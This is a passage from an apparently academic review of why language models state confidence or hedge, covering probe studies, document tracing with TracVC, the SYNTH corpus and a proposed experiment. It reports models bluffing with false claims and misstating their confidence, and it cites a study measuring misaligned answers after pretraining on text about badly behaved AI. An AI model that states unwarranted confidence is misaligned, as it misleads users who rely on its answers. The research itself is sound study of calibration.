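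Miao and Ungar suggest a possible reason why such information goes unused. In their base models, the direction that predicted accuracy and the direction that predicted stated confidence were almost at right angles, so moving along one hardly changes the other. By adjusting stated confidence to match the accuracy probe's predictions, they cut its calibration error on mathematics problems from 35.1 to 3.3 points for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. They also used directions from base models to raise and lower the confidence that the tuned versions stated. The mechanism for stating confidence therefore seems to exist before tuning, though nobody has shown that it also controls hedges in ordinary prose.

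### Trust in a model's own text

One argument for the copying explanation is that a model treats its own earlier output as evidence from a better-informed author. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues partly tested this by showing tuned models a question with an answer and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn.

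All six models were more confident in answers from the assistant's turn. On MMLU, the average difference was 16 points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 points when they used stated percentages and 27 points when they used a scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed differences of 8, 11 and 22 points on the same measures. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options.

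The researchers suggest that a model trusts an answer because it would not have produced one it doubted. But they placed all four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, including ones the model would never have chosen. The extra confidence therefore came from the answer's placement in that turn and how the prompt described it. The prompts for percentages and the verbal scale also referred to "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, so the wording may account for some of the difference.

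Ortega and colleagues argued that a system should learn less from its own actions than from an expert's, because its own guess is not new evidence. These models instead gave extra weight to text marked as their own.

The extra trust probably comes from tuning, since that is when models learn what an assistant's turn is. The experiment can't confirm this, because it compared the two turns only in tuned models. It also doesn't fully test the argument about pretraining, which predicts that a model will trust any earlier text too much, whoever wrote it.

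Their results for base models partly test that prediction. The researchers gave base models the same questions with each option filled in as the answer, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. The probabilities the models gave to "true" were off by only 10 points on average, compared with 29 for the tuned models in the chat format. Models that simply treated every stated answer as true would have given high probabilities to the wrong answers too. The test is only partial because asking whether an answer is true suggests that it might be false, and an ordinary article contains no such cue.

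The argument has more support when a model continues its own working. Miao and Ungar had models solve mathematics problems step by step and measured the probability of the final answer. For what appear to be base models, the calibration error was between 68 and 75 points, probably because the final answer repeats a result the working has already reached and so is easy to predict whether or not the working is right. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many separate workings for each problem, and by that measure base models were underconfident, because different workings often led to different answers. The models' uncertainty was visible across the samples, but a user who receives only one sample sees a single line of reasoning and an answer that follows from it.

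## What happens when the training text or the setting is changed

Base models hedge about as often as the people whose text they continue, but this similarity doesn't prove that the text caused their tone. Tracing a model's replies to particular documents gives better evidence, as does changing the training text or the setting and checking whether the tone changes too.

### Tracing stated confidence to documents

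Researchers could find out what a document taught a model by retraining the model without it and comparing the two versions. Doing this for every document would take far too much computation, so Xia and colleagues estimated the effects with a method called TracVC. The method requires access to a model's training data, so they mainly studied OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public.

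1. They ask a model a question, such as "What genre is Foxy Brown?", and record its answer. They then ask for the probability that the answer is correct, as a number between 0 and 1.

2. They search the training data for the ten documents whose words best match the question and answer. These are the content documents.

3. They search again for the ten documents whose words best match the request for a probability and the model's reply. These are the confidence documents.

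4. They calculate a gradient for each document, which is the direction in which training on it would push the numbers that represent words inside the model. They also calculate the gradient for the recorded exchange.

5. They score each document by how closely its gradient points in the same direction as that of the exchange. The score is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. A high score suggests that training on the document made such an exchange more likely.

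6. They pair every content document with every confidence document and count which one has the higher score.

The result is a ratio:

content-over-confidence ratio = pairs won by content documents / pairs won by confidence documents.

A ratio above 1 suggests that a model's stated confidence is influenced more by text about the subject than by text that merely mentions confidence or probability, and a ratio below 1 suggests the opposite. The table gives the ratios for 4,817 questions from five datasets.

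| Model | Pretraining documents | Later training documents | Both | Both, leaving out the stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

Confidence documents won about 56% of the pairs for OLMo2-13B, which fits the idea that a model can pick up talk of confidence without connecting it to the subject. But content documents won 59% of the pairs for OLMo2-7B and 54% for OLMo-7B. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, though they tested only one larger model.

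Other ways of summarising the scores give different results. OLMo-7B's ratio is above 1, but in more than half of the cases its most influential document was a confidence document from pretraining. OLMo2-13B's ratio is below 1, but content documents had higher average scores.

The last column leaves the model's stated number out of the calculation, and the ratios hardly change. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. It could also mean that the ratios have little to do with the stated number, since a measure of why a model said 0.9 instead of 0.5 should change when the 0.9 is removed.

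The search is also limited because ten documents are a tiny sample of a pretraining corpus, and a search for shared words misses documents that make the same point in different words. Xia and colleagues also acknowledge that individual gradient scores are noisy and sometimes predict the effects of retraining poorly.

The biggest problem with using TracVC to test the copying explanation is how it sorts documents. It would count an encyclopedia article that flatly states Foxy Brown's genre as a content document. If a model copied an assured tone from thousands of such articles, the ratio would go up, as though the model's confidence were well grounded. TracVC can detect the influence of text about confidence, but most of the text that supposedly makes models sound sure is about other subjects.

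Xia and colleagues also compared versions of the same models from different stages of later training. They found that preference tuning and reinforcement learning rarely moved a ratio from one side of 1 to the other, and therefore suggest that pretraining may determine which side it falls on. However, the earliest versions had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which could have determined the side instead.

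### A training corpus with refusals built in

*It's All Training* (2026) describes a change to the training text. Researchers at the company PleIAs and several European universities built SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Much of it consists of questions, reasoning and answers. The researchers trained models on it without separate supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning.

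Turning articles into questions would normally give every question a confident answer, because each question is based on a passage that contains one. To avoid teaching models to answer everything, the researchers made 20% of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Half of these were "negative" queries, a quarter were absurd and a quarter were ambiguous.

They then asked "What do you know about...?" for 500 Wikipedia subjects in the corpus and 600 that they had left out. A language model judged whether each response attempted an answer or abstained. For attempted answers, the researchers measured precision, the share of checkable claims that Wikipedia supported. They compared their largest model with OLMoE, a web-trained chat model that uses about the same number of parameters per token.

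| Subjects | SYNTH model abstained | SYNTH model's precision | Web model abstained | Web model's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In SYNTH | 20% | 82% | 1% | 83% |
| Left out of SYNTH | 67% | 62% | 7% | 81% |
| Left out, with a title that never appears in SYNTH | 74% | 55% | 12% | 78% |

The rise in abstention from 20% to 67% shows that next-token training can teach a model to admit ignorance selectively, since a model that had only copied a fixed rate of refusal would have abstained equally often on both sets of subjects. The mechanism may be the same as in the experiment with unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, where models fell back on the answers attached to those examples. SYNTH contains about 100 variations on each source passage, so subjects with proper answers become familiar, and the model may associate refusals with anything unfamiliar. The researchers didn't test this mechanism.

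The result is consistent with the copying explanation, which allows a model to hedge informatively if its training text expresses doubt in the right places. It is evidence against the idea that training on encyclopedic facts inevitably produces a model that answers every question.

The comparison with the web-trained model is much weaker evidence. OLMoE's precision hardly fell on the left-out subjects, which suggests that its training data had covered many of them. A model needn't abstain on subjects it can describe correctly, so OLMoE's 7% abstention rate isn't evidence that web text teaches bluffing. The SYNTH model still bluffed at times. When it tried to describe a left-out subject, 38% of its checkable claims were false.

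SYNTH is also a poor test of register because it differs from web text in several ways at once. It covers fewer subjects, presents them as questions and answers, adds reasoning and includes deliberate refusals. Any of these differences could affect how often a model abstains. OLMoE also has a different design and had gone through later training.

SYNTH is not entirely free of the effects of later training either. The models that generated its questions and answers had been trained on examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial chat model, so SYNTH could pass on some of Gemini's tone.

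The same paper contains a better-matched pair of models. The researchers trained one 600-million-parameter model on SYNTH and another, with the same design and number of training steps, on ordinary Wikipedia text. The published comparison covers accuracy but not abstention or hedging. Comparing the two models on those measures would hold the type of model constant and keep the source encyclopedic, although the ordinary Wikipedia text covers more articles.

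### Doubt in the reasoning and doubt in the answer

SYNTH's reasoning passages include symbols that mark individual claims as certain or uncertain. The researchers grouped each model's responses by which kind of symbol was more common in the reasoning, then calculated the share of all claims in the answer that Wikipedia supported.

| Parameters | Supported claims after mostly certain reasoning | Supported claims after mostly uncertain reasoning |
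|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 17% | 17% |
| 321 million | 35% | 25% |
| 594 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion, about 1 billion used per token | 50% | 41% |

The symbols were informative about accuracy in the three larger models but not in the smallest. The gap is widest in the 321-million-parameter model and doesn't grow steadily with size. These scores also count a claim as unsupported when the article neither supports nor contradicts it, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more false claims.

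All four models made fewer claims after uncertain reasoning. The three larger ones made about 15% to 20% fewer, and the smallest made about 9% fewer, going from an average of 11.7 to 10.6.

The symbols appear only in the reasoning, which the researchers removed before checking the answers. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to mark doubt informatively in its reasoning, but not that it tells the reader about that doubt. The model might write "uncertain" beside Emil Tarn's birth date in its reasoning and then state the date without qualification in its answer.

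To see what the reasoning contributed, the researchers trained another 600-million-parameter model on the same questions and answers with the reasoning removed. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests barely changed, falling from 42.2% to 41.8%, while accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. One of the largest drops, from 42.6% to 33.5%, was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The paper doesn't report how often this version abstained, so it is unclear whether refusals in the training answers would be enough by themselves to teach a model to abstain. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

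### The same questions in different roles

Ulmer and colleagues changed the setting but not the models. They asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 250 trivia questions in nine settings. In the neutral setting, the model simply answered the questions. In others, it played an employee who wanted to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation, a parent talking to a child, or a citizen invited to meet a monarch.

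In the neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence in either words or numbers, or not at all. When they played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers, even though the prompt told them to pick one option.

People also hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, according to research that Ulmer and colleagues review. The models may therefore be reproducing the way such conversations usually read, as the copying explanation would predict. But the experiment counted any expression of confidence, including both "I am absolutely certain" and "I believe so," so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more hedging.

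The prompt also included an invitation for models to express their confidence "in a natural way", so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. But the invitation was the same in every setting, so it can't by itself explain the differences between settings.

Preference tuning could still have reduced hedging in all nine settings. If it multiplies the odds of hedging by the same factor in each, a model that hedged most with monarchs before tuning will still hedge most with them afterwards. Chat models also learn to follow role descriptions after pretraining, so their sensitivity to roles may not come from pretraining alone.

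The settings also affected how well markers matched accuracy. Ulmer and colleagues measured this with Yule's Y, which compares hedged and boosted answers. If a is the number of hedged wrong answers, b hedged right answers, c boosted wrong answers and d boosted right answers, then

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc)).

If a model gives 16 hedged wrong answers, 4 hedged right ones, 9 boosted wrong ones and 36 boosted right ones, its score is (24 − 6) / (24 + 6) = 0.6. A score of 1 means that all hedged answers were wrong and all boosted ones right, 0 means that wording and correctness were unrelated, and −1 means the reverse of 1.

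Across the tests, the scores ranged from perfect use to a negative relation, in which boosters went with wrong answers. The models' stated percentages were off by as much as 44 points on average. Yule's Y ignores plain statements, so a score may rest on only a few of the 250 answers. Even so, a reader who learned to trust a model's hedges in one setting could not safely assume they would be as informative in another.

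Ulmer and colleagues also asked models 100 questions in each of several academic subjects. In an earlier version of their paper, they report that the models expressed uncertainty most often in international law and moral disputes, and least often in marketing and world religions.

Models could have copied this pattern from their training text, because writers on law and ethics often weigh competing positions, while marketers have little reason to express doubt. The pattern could also be appropriate if questions about disputed subjects are harder to answer. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare subjects on which a model is equally accurate and count the hedges in human writing about each.

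Neither experiment changes the kind of document the model is continuing. A more direct test of the copying explanation would be to prompt a base model for Emil Tarn's birth date with the opening of an encyclopedia article, and separately with a question in a forum thread. If the explanation is right, the model should hedge more in the forum thread.

### Different pretraining followed by the same tuning

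Changing the setting shows how a model applies the habits it already has. Researchers can find out where those habits come from only by training models on different text and keeping everything else the same.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested how pretraining text affects misalignment, rather than confidence. It varied how much text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI the pretraining data contained, then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with unfiltered text. The later training had reduced misalignment in all the models, but differences from pretraining remained.

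Unexpectedly, the model with extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that exposure to a bad habit in pretraining can make the habit easier for later training to target. Extra assertive text might therefore fail to make a chat model more assertive, even if it clearly affects the base model.

Other work also suggests that habits learned in pretraining persist. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two 2025 studies of safety training in which behaviours learned during pretraining proved hard to remove later. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the base model. If the same is true of hedging, a base model that hedges often should become a chat model that hedges more than most. But neither misalignment nor safety training is closely comparable to tone.

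*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* is more relevant to hedging because it extends its account of unfamiliar examples to training with rewards. On that account, a model facing an unfamiliar question should give whichever response earns the highest average reward across the unfamiliar training examples. If a hedged guess earns more than an unhedged one on these examples, the model should learn to hedge when a question is unfamiliar. This supports the idea that later training can create informative doubt, but it doesn't show what happens when only the pretraining text changes.

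Researchers rarely vary pretraining text in a controlled way, partly because doing so takes so much computing power. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) argues that repeating the pretraining of large language models with different mixtures of text would require far too much. The study instead used small models and artificial tasks, varying the share of one kind of data and then applying the same fine-tuning each time.

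*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) uses less compute by carrying out many pretraining experiments in a single run, each of which changes only a small part of the text. In tests that continued training an existing model, changing 0.001% of the tokens generally had no measurable effect, while changing 0.1% had significant effects. Changing 5% made the model slightly worse at predicting other text.

The effect of hedging is difficult to study in a single shared training run, because one model can't have both a high and a low overall hedging rate. Researchers could use a different rate for each subject, but the tone of one subject might spread to another. Training separate models would give a clearer answer.

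### Designing a decisive experiment

The experiment should vary how often hedges appear in the training text separately from where they appear. It should also keep the facts in the text the same, so that any difference in tone can't come from differences in what the models could learn.

Invented biographies would make this possible. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses artificial people, each with a unique name and six attributes, including a birth date, a birthplace and a university. No fact about a person follows from the others, so a model can't work out a missing date. Earlier research suggests that small models store and use these facts much as large models store and use real ones.

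Suppose the corpus covers 1,000 well-known people, each with 100 differently worded biographies, and 100,000 obscure people with one biography each. The two groups then contribute equal amounts of text. Every date is true, so the hedges can't mark writers' errors. They can only vary in how well they match what the model will find hard to learn.

Researchers would make four versions of this corpus, differing only in their use of hedges such as "probably". They would hedge 2% of birth dates in two versions and 20% in the other two. At each rate, they would spread the hedges evenly in one version and concentrate them on obscure people in the other. They would then train one model on each version, adding the same ordinary text to all four so that the models could learn to write.

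The table shows what pure copying would produce if the models correctly answered 90% of questions about well-known people and 10% of questions about obscure people, with equal numbers of each.

| Invented corpus | Hedging rate, well-known people | Hedging rate, obscure people | Wrong when hedged | Wrong when plain | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few hedges, spread evenly | 2% | 2% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
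| Few hedges, mostly on obscure people | 0.4% | 3.6% | 82% | 49% | 33 points |
| Many hedges, spread evenly | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Many hedges, mostly on obscure people | 4% | 36% | 82% | 42% | 40 points |

If the base models failed to follow this pattern, that would be evidence against the copying explanation even before any tuning. For example, if a base model hedged more about obscure people after training on text with evenly spread hedges, its wording would depend on its own uncertainty, which copying doesn't explain.

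All four base models would then go through the same supervised fine-tuning. The examples should teach the question-and-answer format through tasks such as sorting lists, because factual answers would introduce a hedging habit of their own. Separate copies of each model would then go through one of four further kinds of training:

- preference tuning with ordinary judges, who tend to mark down hedges;
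- preference tuning with judges whose choices don't depend on hedges;
- training that rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones;
- training that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for "I don't know".

Each explanation predicts a different result.

| Explanation | Prediction after tuning | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from pretraining text | Models trained on more hedges still hedge more, and only concentrated hedges remain informative | All four models hedge alike even when the judges are neutral about hedges |
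| Preference tuning | Ordinary judges make hedges rare in all four models, while neutral judges leave them more common | The choice of judges makes almost no difference to hedging |
| Right-or-wrong scoring | Without a penalty, all four models guess about obscure people, but with one they decline more often | The penalty has no effect on how often models guess |

A mixed result is quite likely. With the mild bias used earlier, preference tuning would reduce hedging rates of 20% and 2% to about 4% and 0.3%, removing most of the hedges but leaving the effect of the training text easy to see. With a penalty as heavy as the one in the OpenAssistant reward model, hedges would almost disappear from all four models. The experiment could therefore measure how much each stage contributes.

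At a hedging rate of 0.3%, 2,000 questions would yield only about six hedged answers, too few to tell whether a model hedges more often when it is wrong. Researchers could instead measure the probability that each model assigns to a hedge before the date, and check whether it is higher for people whose dates the model gets wrong. They would also need to test several hedging phrases, since a model might switch from "probably" to "records suggest".

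The models shouldn't be too small, because a negative result might then only show that they lacked the capacity to use hedges well. PleIAs trained its 56-million-parameter model in about 11 hours on 16 processors, but the symbols in that model's reasoning did not track its accuracy. Pretraining the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model took 843 processor-hours, so four corpora with three runs each would take roughly 10,000, plus a little for tuning. That is less than the 16,044 processor-hours PleIAs used for all its work on SYNTH.

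A fifth corpus could test the role of register directly. It would describe similar people in encyclopedia articles that hedge 2% of birth dates and in forum posts that hedge 20%. If the base model copies its training text, it should hedge about 2% of birth dates when continuing an article and about 20% when continuing a post. Researchers could then apply supervised fine-tuning with no examples of factual answers and ask the model for the birth dates in a chat. A hedging rate near 2% would suggest that the assistant answers like an encyclopedia, and a rate near 20% that it answers more like a forum user.
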